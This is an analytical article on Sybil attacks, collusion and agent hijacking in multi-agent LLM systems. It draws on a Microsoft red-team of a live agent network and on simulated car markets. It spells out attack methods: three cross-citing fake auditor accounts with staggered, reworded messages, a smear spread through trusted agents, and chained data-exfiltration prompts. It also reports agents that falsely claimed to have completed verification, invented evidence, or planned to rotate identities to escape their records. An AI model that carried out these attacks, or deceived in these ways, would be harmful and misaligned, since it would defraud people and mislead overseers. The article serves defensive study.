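# Fake identities and collusion in the red-teaming of multi-agent AI systems

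## What Sybil attacks, collusion and red-teaming are

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that exchange messages or act in a shared environment. Most such agents are large language models with software that lets them use tools, keep a memory and carry out tasks with little supervision. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of a company where, when somebody new joins, an HR agent handles the hiring, IT agents open the accounts, and finance agents set up the pay.

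The finance agent in this arrangement cannot look at the new employee. It acts on messages from other agents, so a fraudster who can get the right messages to it doesn't need to break into the payroll software. Researchers study such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find and measure its weaknesses. One open question is whether several attacking agents do more harm than one, and people who try to answer it easily mix up attacks that work in different ways.

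### Fake names, partners and captured agents

Suppose the company also lets outside agents into the process, and the finance agent pays a signing bonus once three referees' agents have confirmed the new employee's record. A fraudster who has invented an employee could obtain these confirmations in at least three ways.

The fraudster can pose as all three referees alone, under three names. This is a Sybil attack. Each name is a Sybil identity, which looks independent of the others although one attacker controls them all. An attacker may pose as three auditors on a live network of agents, or as several rival sellers in a simulated car market.

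Alternatively, the three referees could be separate agents with genuine identities, each acting for its own principal (the person or organisation it represents). The agents agree to confirm the false record and share the bonus. This is collusion, which means coordination among agents towards an end that harms the system or its other members.

The referees may also be honest but have agents that the fraudster has tampered with. The usual method is what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls agent hijacking. An attacker plants malicious instructions in data that an agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository, and the agent follows them. The result is a compromised agent, meaning a legitimate agent whose behaviour an attacker has changed. Its name and credentials are still valid, and its principal may not notice the change.

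In all three cases, the finance agent receives three confirmations from three names, but different defences would have stopped the fraud. Proof that the names belong to three different firms defeats the Sybil attack but not the other two. To stop collusion, one would want to read the messages between the referees, but *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that legal and privacy rules forbid organisations to share their logs wholesale. A system also can't ban coordination, since agents from different firms meet in order to cooperate. The paper is a position paper, so it argues that these dangers are plausible but does not measure how often they occur.

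The categories can also overlap. Ko and colleagues describe how one compromised agent can send adversarial messages that compromise its neighbours, which then do the same to their own neighbours. An attacker could start such a chain from a Sybil identity. A coalition is the whole set of agents that collude or that an attacker has compromised together, and a coordinated attack is one in which several agents or identities follow a joint plan.

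### Why a system cannot rule out duplicate names

The classic account of the many-names problem is older than language-model agents and comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do work for one another without a central server. Such networks protect themselves by redundancy. If three machines each hold a copy of a file, one hostile machine cannot destroy it. In 2002 Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked what happens if the three machines are one machine. (A colleague at Microsoft Research, Brian Zill, suggested the name, which comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities.)

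Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual machine or participant, from an identity, the name it presents to others. A participant can learn about a stranger from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from other participants it has no particular reason to trust. Douceur examines how much a participant can learn from the last two sources when there is no trusted authority.

A participant who tests the others directly must demand something that one entity could not do under two names at once. The tester might send every applicant a computational puzzle with a short deadline, or make each one store a large block of unique data. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system wants to admit can pass the test under ρ names, so a machine fifty times as powerful as the minimum yields fifty identities. The tester must also test everyone at the same time, because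 otherwise the attacker can reuse one machine to solve the puzzle under one name after another, without limit.

Vouching does not fix this. If a system admits any newcomer vouched for by three accepted members, three dishonest members can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. A single dishonest member with four times the minimum resources can do the same after passing the tests under three identities. Even a weak attacker can gain several identities if the honest members test at different times. With thirty honest members, the attacker can pass the test for three of them under one name, then for the next three under another, and end with ten names, each with three honest vouchers. Douceur points out that this reduces the share of bad participants a system can survive. If each bad entity can hold ten identities, a system that tolerates one third of its identities being faulty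 tolerates only one thirtieth of its entities being faulty.

A system without an authority can keep out duplicate identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test one another simultaneously, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity exceeds the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. He reaches this result even though his model favours the defenders by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can block communication.

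The argument still allows trusted authorities as a defense, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive at scale, and also has to revoke lost and stolen certificates. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a network that identifies its members by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns those addresses, and a change in how they are assigned can make Sybil attacks possible again.

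For AI agents, the risk of Sybil attacks depends heavily on the setting. Reid and colleagues consider only agents controlled by one organisation and assume a trusted network of authenticated participants, so the organisation itself is the authority. Ko and colleagues write that agents from different companies often have no common authority to verify their identities. Douceur's problem then applies in full, and resources are far from equal when one participant rents a data centre and another has a single account.

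### How many fake voters it takes

Voting is the simplest way for a group of agents to reach a decision, but an attacker can change the result by adding fake voters. For example, suppose seven honest agents vote on whether an invoice is genuine, and four say no and three say yes. An attacker who wants the invoice paid can tie the vote with one fake voter and win 5 to 4 with two. If all seven honest agents vote no, the attacker needs eight fake voters to win, because seven only produce a tie.

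An attacker can change a vote's outcome with fewer compromised agents than fake ones, because a compromised agent takes a vote away from one side and gives it to the other. In the 4 to 3 case, compromising one agent from the majority is enough to reverse the result.

| Honest vote | Fake voters needed to reverse it | Majority agents to compromise instead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 to 2 | 4 | 2 |
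| 6 to 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 to 0 | 8 | 4 |

Damage here grows in steps as the number of attackers increases. In the closest vote, the first fake voter blocks a majority, the second reverses the decision, and the third to the hundredth add nothing. An experimenter who tries only one fake voter might conclude that the system is fairly robust, while one who tries only unanimous groups might conclude that small numbers of fakes are harmless. Both would have measured correctly, but in unrepresentative cases.

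*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) replies to this worry that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only if the loyal voters were almost evenly split, in which case neither decision could count as a bad one. That is reasonable for generals choosing between two defensible plans. It is much less reassuring for the invoice, which is either genuine or forged however the honest agents vote. The argument also assumes that the traitors remain few.

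The table also treats the honest votes as fixed, but agents in a discussion read one another's messages and may change their votes. Reid and colleagues list conformity bias among the failures of such groups, meaning that agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. If two fake voters speak first and an honest agent follows them, the attacker needs fewer fake identities than the table shows.

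### Agreement among unreliable participants

Computer scientists had a theory of lying participants well before they studied Sybil identities. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved the theory's best-known result, that without signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement if up to f of them are faulty. In the proof, the members are processors that send each other private messages, and each holds a value, such as its clock reading. At the end, all sound processors must have the same list of values, which must be correct for every sound processor but can contain anything for the faulty ones.

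The generals example is the easiest way to see why three members cannot cope with one liar. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander but hears from Lieutenant 2 that the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which, because the messages are the same in both cases. Lieutenant 1 has to attack if the commander is loyal, so the only safe rule is to obey the commander whatever Lieutenant 2 reports. The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2, so when a traitorous commander sends different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

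Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger groups by a reduction. If some procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

The problem is solvable with four members and one traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, and each tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant then follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and so make the same choice.

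This guarantee assumes that the number of participants is fixed, that at most f of them are faulty, and that the receiver of a message always knows who sent it. Sybil identities undermine these assumptions by letting one faulty participant hold several names. If an attacker adds three names to the seven honest agents, the group has ten members, which is exactly 3 × 3 + 1, so the guarantee holds. A fourth name brings the group to eleven, but tolerating four faulty members requires thirteen. Each fake name adds one member and raises the required size by three, so the defenders cannot restore the guarantee by waiting for the group to grow.

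Signatures remove the 3f + 1 bound but not this difficulty. Pease and colleagues show that if nobody can falsify a message while passing it on, sound processors can agree however many others are faulty. But a signature proves only that a message came from the holder of a certain key, not that two keys have different holders. Douceur observed that most earlier research on electronic identity dealt with forgery and persistence but neglected distinctness.

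Crossing the bound removes a guarantee but does not necessarily cause damage, so an attacker with four names may still fail. When all agents read the same public board, no agent can tell one colleague "yes" and another "no", so the Byzantine generals problem does not arise. Fake votes still count, however.

### How red teams measure an attack

Proofs of this kind concern the worst case. Experiments are needed to learn how language-model agents actually behave under attack. Reid and colleagues recommend red-teaming multi-agent systems because the agents can interact in too many ways to simply wait for rare failures to appear. Their suggestions include giving agents contradictory goals, breaking communication channels, and inserting a malfunctioning or adversarial agent to see how far the problems spread.

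Such an experiment needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. In the signing-bonus case, the threat model might be that the attacker knows three confirmations release the money, can run up to three agents, cannot see the finance agent's instructions, and wants the bonus paid. Changing any part of this, such as letting the attacker run thirty agents, means the experiment tests a different attack.

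The usual result of red-teaming is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines what conclusions such a rate can support. The paper deals mainly with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but its analysis is intended for red-teaming generally. In its account, a threat model has three components: the criteria for success, the distribution of goals from which test cases are drawn, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The measured rate estimates the probability of success under that threat model, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate in a wider population of patients.

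On this view, two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each experiment measured its own probability properly. Both requirements can easily fail. A red team often relies on a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple text filter or another language model, and it can make mistakes. If it counts the finance agent's promise to pay as a payment, the measured rate is too high. The choice of test cases matters as much. Suppose that half of the test groups split 4 to 3 and half are unanimous. Any number of fake voters from two to seven then succeeds in 50 per cent of cases, and eight succeed in all of them. A different mix of groups would give different rates for the same attack.

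Researchers who study coordination can also mistake the effect of repeated attempts for teamwork. CAISI found in its hijacking tests that counting several attempts may give a more realistic picture than counting one. But if a lone attacker succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, five attackers who each make one independent attempt will succeed at least once in about 41 per cent of trials (1 − 0.9⁵), without any coordination.

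The phrase "single-agent" is also confusing because it has two meanings. A single-agent test examines one agent in isolation. For example, a researcher sends the finance agent a fraudulent request, with no other agents present, and records whether it pays. Reid and colleagues recommend using single-agent performance as a baseline for judging the group, but warn that a group of individually safe agents may still be unsafe. A single-agent attack is an attack by one agent under one identity inside a multi-agent system, such as one dishonest referee among honest ones.

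Comparing a test of an isolated agent with an attack on a group shows how being in a group affects an agent. Ko and colleagues cite evaluations of this type, in which harmful prompts succeeded more often as the number of agents grew. These results provide little evidence about coordination, since the attackers need not have worked together. To measure the effect of coordination, a researcher has to keep the group and the goal the same, give one attacker and several attackers the same number of attempts, and check whether the joint plan still makes a difference.

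## Three fake auditors on Microsoft's live network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) describes four attacks by the company's researchers on an internal Microsoft platform. More than 100 AI agents run on the platform around the clock, each acting for a human principal. One of the attacks was an almost textbook Sybil attack, in which a single attacker posed as three auditors who vouched for one another.

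The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models, and had different instructions and memories. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agent then acted without waiting for its principal. Agents could post in a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay other agents and trade goods in a marketplace. By the time of the tests, they had been conversing for weeks.

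The platform's protections limited what an account could do but didn't establish who ran it. Agents voted one another's posts up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. This is a simple reputation system, which scores participants using ratings or records of their past behaviour. Agents also had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform limited how often they could use their tools.

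Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes an earlier red-teaming of live agents. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer, and the paper reports eleven case studies. Microsoft's researchers looked specifically for failures that arise between agents and that testing each agent alone would not reveal.

### An audit that confirmed itself

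The attacker needed only the platform's standard registration to open three accounts with official-sounding names. Microsoft's network was inside one organisation, yet one person could still register as three auditors. The trusted authority in Douceur's argument keeps out Sybil identities only if it checks who is behind each name.

Each account then sent the victim a direct message about the same invented audit. The attacker varied the wording and staggered the timing so that the messages would look unrelated. Each message named the other two senders as co-auditors who could confirm the request, so a cautious victim that checked with them would be asking the attacker.

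Microsoft Research describes three victims. The first received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with a structured report. It named five agents with which it had actually exchanged direct messages, summarised each conversation, and included timestamps and message counts. The second worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. The third ran a function that wrote the attacker's text into its own system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. This is arguably the worst outcome, because the text can keep influencing the agent after the conversation ends. The victims' principals were unaware of these exchanges.

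Another agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs showed that it had not.

Some agents refused. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach "social engineering by consensus". Both agents objected that the request offered agreement among strangers instead of proof. The timing was also a clue, since three unrelated auditors would rarely write within eight seconds of one another. But the official-sounding names may have helped the attacker. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing authenticates the claim.

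### What three confirmations are worth

It is sensible to trust a claim more after three people have confirmed it, provided they really are different people. Suppose the victim starts with odds of 1 to 10 that the audit is real, a probability of about 9 per cent, and that such a message is four times as likely to arrive if the audit is real as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, each independent message multiplies the odds by four. Three messages multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the odds become 64 to 10, a probability of 64/74, or about 86 per cent.

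If one source is behind all three names, only the first message counts as evidence, because an attacker who has decided to run the fraud will send the other two anyway. The odds stay at 4 to 10, which is a probability of 4/14, or about 29 per cent.

| Messages received | Probability the audit is real, independent senders | Probability the audit is real, one source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
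| 2 | 62% | 29% |
| 3 | 86% | 29% |

Asking a co-auditor doesn't help, for the same reason. The attacker's second account will confirm a fake audit just as a genuine co-auditor would confirm a real one. A check is useful only if its answer would be different for a fake audit. If the victim asked its own principal, and a "yes" were twenty times as likely for a real audit as for a fake one, that answer would raise the odds that the audit was real from 4:10 to 80:10, a probability of about 89 per cent. This is slightly better than three independent messages from strangers.

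In practice the victim doesn't know whether the senders are independent, and even a small doubt makes a large difference. Suppose the factor of four arises because a sender writes 80 per cent of the time if the audit is real and 20 per cent if it is not. If the victim thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the three names share one source, its confidence after three messages should be about 67 per cent, instead of the 86 per cent for senders known to be independent. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, its confidence should be about 39 per cent.

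Confidence falls this fast because three independent senders would all vouch for a false audit only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), while a single source behind three names would do so 20 per cent of the time. Agreement should therefore make the victim more confident but also more suspicious that the names share a source. In the example, its estimate of that probability should rise from 10 to about 34 per cent once all three messages have arrived.

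Reading the messages more carefully can't fully solve this problem. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with two identical reports, each from a source that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the reader should be 70 per cent confident, and if it is independent, about 84.5 per cent. The reports look the same in both cases, so any single confidence figure the reader chooses will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

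Bara also measured what happens when a system counts copies as separate evidence. A small language model read invented memos about a company's revenue and estimated the total up to 32 times from the same memo. A method that treated these estimates as independent produced ranges that should have contained the true figure 95 per cent of the time. They did so 94 per cent of the time with one estimate but only 26 per cent with 32, because the extra estimates made the ranges much narrower without making the combined estimate much more accurate.

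Three real auditors who had read the same file would give reports that were neither copies nor fully independent. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate the value of three agreeing reports from one source when each report is right 65 per cent of the time. The three reports are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 or 1.27 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and one if they are copies. These values depend on the 65 per cent figure, so they don't apply directly to the audit example.

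When Shao and colleagues told models exactly how the reports depended on each other, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed them almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three copies as about 2.9 independent reports. The victims in Microsoft's test didn't have this information, because the attacker hid the dependence from them.

Models also differ in how much the independence of sources affects their choices when they do have this information. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the evidence came from independent sources. This shifted the choices of GPT-5.4 by 70.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7 by 55.0, and GPT-6 Sol by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol instead followed the sources' track records, and swapping these completely reversed its choices. An agent built on such a model might discount reports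 from three new accounts because they have no track record, but it could be an easy target for an attacker who works through agents with good records.

### A smear carried by real agents

In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker used the reputations of real agents instead of inventing new ones. Without posting anything directly, the attacker manipulated a trusted agent into posting on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and comment on it.

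The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that had posted the accusation wrote 108 of them, while the other 41 wrote fewer than five each on average. Some agents invented evidence, including a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The first poster's principal had neither written nor approved the accusation, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker.

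The commenters were agents that had been compromised or had joined in, not Sybil identities. Proof that 42 different agents had written the comments would have made the accusation look stronger. But the error in reasoning is the same as in the audit. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to the reports a system already has, whoever sends it. By this definition, a comment that merely repeats the accusation is an epistemic Sybil even when the agent that wrote it has a genuine identity.

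The comment count measures how much activity the attack produced, which is only loosely related to harm. Microsoft Research does not report how far the target's score fell, whether it lost access to tools, or whether other agents stopped dealing with it. It also does not separate the agents that the attacker nudged from those that joined unprompted, so readers can't tell how much the smear spread on its own.

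Counting comments may also miss agents that accepted the accusation without saying so, if Microsoft's agents behaved like those in *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026). In that study, groups of ten agents discussed factual questions while some members argued for a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the honest agents what they thought. With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer in private on 51.6 per cent of turns but endorsed it publicly on 19.7 per cent.

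### Attacks that needed only one message

The other two attacks on the network each started with one message from one attacker. In the first, the attacker presented the message as a relay game and asked an agent to send back private data from its principal's wallet and pass the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. The victims' principals had to pay for the more than 100 model calls it used.

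All six agents in the relay complied, but they were one small group. If each agent independently had a 61 per cent chance of complying, all six would still comply about once in twenty attempts. The relay is therefore good evidence that most such agents would comply, but not that nearly all would.

In the second attack, the attacker tried to get a principal's personal data without contacting the principal or their agent. The attacker told an intermediary agent to act as the target agent's "onboarding buddy" and report back on the target's setup. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questions, with nothing in them that pointed to the attacker. Over five messages, the target agent disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the intermediary passed these details to the attacker.

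| Attack | What the attacker used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake audit | Three accounts that cited one another | "Many agents" complied |
| Smear | One trusted agent and a few others to promote its post | 299 comments from 42 agents |
| Relay | One message | All six agents disclosed wallet data |
| Intermediary | One message | Four kinds of personal data about one principal |

The single-message attacks obtained data at least as sensitive as anything the fake auditors are known to have received. The attacks had different goals and victims, so this doesn't show that Sybil identities are useless. But it does make the benefit of extra identities harder to measure on this network, because three fake auditors cannot do better where one message already succeeds with every agent. Measuring that benefit requires a request that often fails when it comes from a lone stranger.

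### No success rate and no lone auditor

In its post, Microsoft Research reports only that "many agents complied" with the fake audit. It does not give the number of agents the attacker approached or the number that disclosed something, so readers cannot calculate an attack success rate.

The post also reports no test with only one fake auditor, so it is unclear how much the false corroboration mattered. Suppose that 65 per cent of agents complied with three auditors. The corroboration added almost nothing if 60 per cent would have complied with one, but caused nearly all the damage if only 5 per cent would have. The relay gives some reason to suspect that it added little, because six agents handed over wallet data at the request of one sender with no corroboration. But the refusals quoted above show that at least some agents noticed the false consensus and treated it as a warning sign.

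Huang and colleagues did include a lone attacker. With no attacker, 0.6 per cent of honest agents ended the discussion with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8 per cent and three raised it to 60.5 per cent, so most of the increase came from the first attacker and the next two together added about 16 percentage points. Even that addition is hard to interpret, because every agent spoke once per round, so three attackers sent three times as many messages as one. A lone attacker who repeated the claim three times per round might have done as well. The task was also different, since an agent loses nothing by agreeing with a false fact but has a reason to be careful when asked for private data.

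The choice of models could matter as much as the number of auditors. Microsoft Research reports that in its earlier tests of a simulated marketplace, smaller models such as GPT-4o were highly vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in what they read, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. GPT-4o was also on the network with the fake auditors. The account of that exercise does not break down the results by model, so the victims might have been mainly the older models.

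The exercise's few well-documented victims are enough to show that the attack can work on agents with real principals and weeks of history, and that votes and posting limits did not prevent it.

### Refusals that spread

Some agents became harder to attack over time. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, but it began to post frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy, which became one of the top posts on the forum. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had previously succeeded. Microsoft Research reports that new agents picked up these norms before they encountered any attack.

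This is encouraging, but the norms spread much as the smear did. In both cases a popular post changed how other agents behaved. This time the post happened to give good advice, but an attacker could try to plant bad advice the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "instilling norms" among the things an attacker can do with multiple identities.

The spread of norms also makes the tests harder to compare. The attacks set off the discussion that led to the manifesto, so the agents may have been warier late in the exercise than early on. If the researchers now tried one fake auditor on the same agents, a low success rate might only reflect what the agents had learned from the previous three. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to restore the agents' memories before each test or use a fresh group. The published account also doesn't measure how much the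 norms helped, beyond the observation that some agents refused what others had accepted.

### Checking that confirmations are independent

Microsoft Research proposes several safeguards. Agents should require a reason before they act and should not believe a claim merely because several peers repeat it. Developers should train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input. Platform operators should log who told what to whom, limit how far and how fast messages travel, and quarantine suspected outbreaks. Humans should have a reliable way to intervene. The researchers do not report testing any of these measures.

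Limiting how many times agents can forward a message would have shortened the relay. It would do little against the "onboarding buddy" attack, which needed only one intermediary, unless the operator also blocked most ordinary delegation. Logs would help more against that attack because they could connect the friendly questions to the attacker's original request.

The most relevant proposal for the fake audit is what the researchers call "Sybil resistance and independence checks", which include counting principals instead of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. This check would count the three auditors as one, provided that registration ties each account to a real person. It would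 not have stopped the smear, which used agents that belonged to other people.

An attacker can easily defeat a system that instead looks for messages that resemble each other. Bara tested a method that groups reports by the similarity of their wording and treats each group as one source. Changing only the wording altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while changing the true number of sources from one to four altered it by 0.04. The test was deliberately artificial and covered only one method, but Microsoft's attacker varied the wording of the three messages, and a language model makes that very easy.

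Records of where each report came from are a better basis, but they also have limits. Bara points out that such records can show that two reports share a source but can't rule it out, because a shared source may go unrecorded. Participants also have a motive to falsify the records if independent reports carry more weight.

An agent could avoid the problem by always counting agreeing messages as one, but then it would ignore genuine confirmation. In the audit example, three independent auditors would leave its estimate at 29 per cent when 86 per cent is correct, and it might refuse a legitimate request. Shao and colleagues measured a similar effect when they instructed models to count each source once, using only its earliest report. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave worse answers under this instruction, because both had weighed the evidence correctly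 without it.

When an agent receives a request as sensitive as an audit, changing whom it asks for confirmation is probably easier than changing how it counts the answers. The victim agents on Microsoft's network took the co-auditors' names from the messages they were trying to verify. If they had asked their own principals, or looked up the audit in a company directory that the attacker could not edit, the number of fake auditors would not have mattered.

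## One seller behind many names in a simulated car market

In a simulation, researchers can run the same market with different numbers of fake identities and add up the cost of the fraud. Microsoft did neither on its live network. Karten, Crow and Jin used simulation in *Agent Bazaar* (May 2026), which has two markets where language models trade with one another. In one, the Lemon Market, a single deceptive principal sells used cars under as many as nine names. Crow had already presented both markets that April in a Princeton senior thesis, *Agent Bazaar* (2026).

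A lemon is a car with hidden faults. The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that buyers who can't tell lemons from good cars will only pay the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which makes the average car worse and lowers the price further. Dishonest sellers can therefore harm the market as a whole as well as the buyers they cheat.

### How the simulated market works

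Each run has 12 sellers and 12 buyers and lasts 50 steps. Gemini 3 Flash plays the sellers, and the researchers try different models as buyers. At each step, a buyer looks at some of the listings and either bids on one car or passes. It sees the price and a written description but learns the car's true quality only after buying it. It then votes the seller up or down, and these votes determine the seller's reputation.

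The deceptive principal controls K of the 12 sellers, where K is 0, 3, 6 or 9, and the rest are honest. Its listings use five writing styles, including formal, casual and technical, so that its sellers do not all sound alike. The researchers tested each value of K with reputations visible and with reputations hidden, and ran each setting with three random seeds (starting points for the simulation's chance events). This gives 24 runs per buyer model, but small differences between settings may be due to chance because each setting has only three runs.

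These fake sellers are useful because they take up more of the listings and because the principal can lose any one of them without much harm. They don't need to vouch for one another the way Microsoft's fake auditors did.

### Replacing a ruined name

A new seller starts with a reputation of 0.8. When the reputation of one of the principal's names falls below 0.3, the principal retires that name and opens a new one at 0.8. This practice, called identity rotation, caps the penalty for fraud.

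In a simplified example of how the cap works, a seller's reputation is the share of positive votes among its last ten, and a new name starts with eight positive votes and two negative ones. Every cheated buyer votes against the seller, and each new negative vote replaces a positive one. Five frauds bring the name down to 0.3 and a sixth brings it to 0.2, so the principal replaces it. The seventh victim then sees a new name with a reputation of 0.8. A seller with only one name would reach zero after eight frauds.

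A new name also makes the buyers' own memories useless. A buyer can avoid a seller that cheated it, but it has no record of that seller's new name.

A fraudster with a single name could rotate it in the same way, so the benefit of rotation is separate from the benefit of holding several names at once. Because all the main runs used the same threshold of 0.3, the experiment doesn't show how much the fraudster gained from being able to start again.

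Rotation in Agent Bazaar is a rule of the simulation, but there is some evidence that models would come up with it themselves. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with ten separate GPT-4o sellers, each instructed only to maximise its own profit. When the researchers asked the sellers about their plans, an average of 63.4 per cent planned to shed a bad record by returning under a new identity. This figure measures stated plans, which may differ from what the sellers would actually do.

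An obvious remedy is to trust new names less. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) argue that people can still cooperate a good deal when names are easy to replace, if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members at first. However, this treatment also falls on honest newcomers. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) finds a similar trade-off in a mathematical model, where giving newcomers the highest reputation produces the most welfare but prevents identity resets only under limited conditions. If new names in the car market started at 0.3 instead of 0.8, the principal would gain little by switching, but an honest new seller would look like a fraudulent one that the principal was about to replace.

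### The cost of one fraudulent sale

Suppose a buyer pays $45,000 for a car that the seller describes as mint. A mint car would be worth $50,000, so the buyer expects to gain $5,000. The car is actually in poor condition and worth a tenth as much, $5,000. The buyer has lost $40,000 and would need eight honest purchases, each gaining $5,000, to make up for it.

The $45,000 price would not look suspicious to a buyer, because it is normal for the car described. The researchers' guide to typical prices puts mint cars at $42,500 to $50,000 and poor ones at $2,500 to $9,000. The buyer has to rely on the wording of the listing, the seller's reputation and its own past dealings, and the seller undermines the last two by rotating names.

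A deposit would make the lie less profitable. Lei and colleagues tested this with cheaper goods. A seller earned $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $6 from passing off a low-quality product as high-quality. Sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if the buyer successfully challenged it, so being caught cost them $2 overall. When deposits were available, the average number of fraudulent sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0. Each condition had only five runs, but the difference is large.

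The seller could have sold the poor car honestly for about $5,000, so lying earns an extra $40,000. A deposit deters the lie if the deposit multiplied by the chance of a successful claim is more than $40,000. For example, a $50,000 deposit works if more than 80 per cent of cheated buyers successfully claim it. Changing names doesn't help the seller, because each new name needs its own deposit.

Other proposals are meant to make extra names less useful. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payment records so that fake customers must spend real money with providers the buyer already uses. *AgentValve* (2026) caps the total amount honest agents can lose, however many identities an attacker creates.

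### Revenue, lost trade and reputation

The fraudster earned less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue with three names, which made up 25 per cent of the seller identities, and between 10 and 17 per cent with nine names, which made up 75 per cent. If buyers had chosen sellers at random and paid similar prices, the two shares would have been about equal, so buyers evidently avoided most of the fraudulent listings. With nine fake names, an average honest seller earned between 15 and 27 times as much as an average fake one.

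The fraud did substantial harm by reducing trade. At first, about 10 of the 12 buyers bid at each step, but eventually only 6 did. Over 50 steps, that drop amounts to about 200 missing bids, which the fraudster's revenue does not reflect.

Lost trade counts as harm because an honest sale benefits both sides. In the market that Lei and colleagues built, an honest sale of a high-quality product is worth $4 to the buyer and $4 to the seller, or $8 in total. A fraudulent sale earns the seller $6 and costs the buyer $4, for a combined gain of $2. If a suspicious buyer refuses a good product, nobody gains. The buyer would rather miss a good deal than be cheated, but the missed deal is the greater loss for the market as a whole.

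More trade isn't always better, though, since buyers may trade because they are careless. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets in which customers depend on an expert who knows more than they do. Over 16 rounds, most customers learned to take part, but the experts did not become more honest. The customers mainly looked for low prices and mostly ignored the experts' incentives, which made them easy to exploit.

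Lost trade can also make the fraudster's share of revenue grow faster than its sales. Suppose the market shrinks from ten sales per step to six at the same average price, while the fraudster's share rises from 5 to 15 per cent. Its sales rise only from 0.5 to 0.9 per step, even though its share has tripled.

Consumer surplus, the value of what buyers receive minus what they pay, avoids some of these problems. The fraudulent sale above counts as −$40,000 and the honest purchase as +$5,000. Fraud and missed purchases both lower the total, and Karten, Crow and Jin conclude that the fraud reduced consumer welfare. But consumer surplus leaves out the honest sellers' lost profits, and it can hide individual losses, since one buyer's $40,000 loss and eight buyers' $5,000 gains add up to zero.

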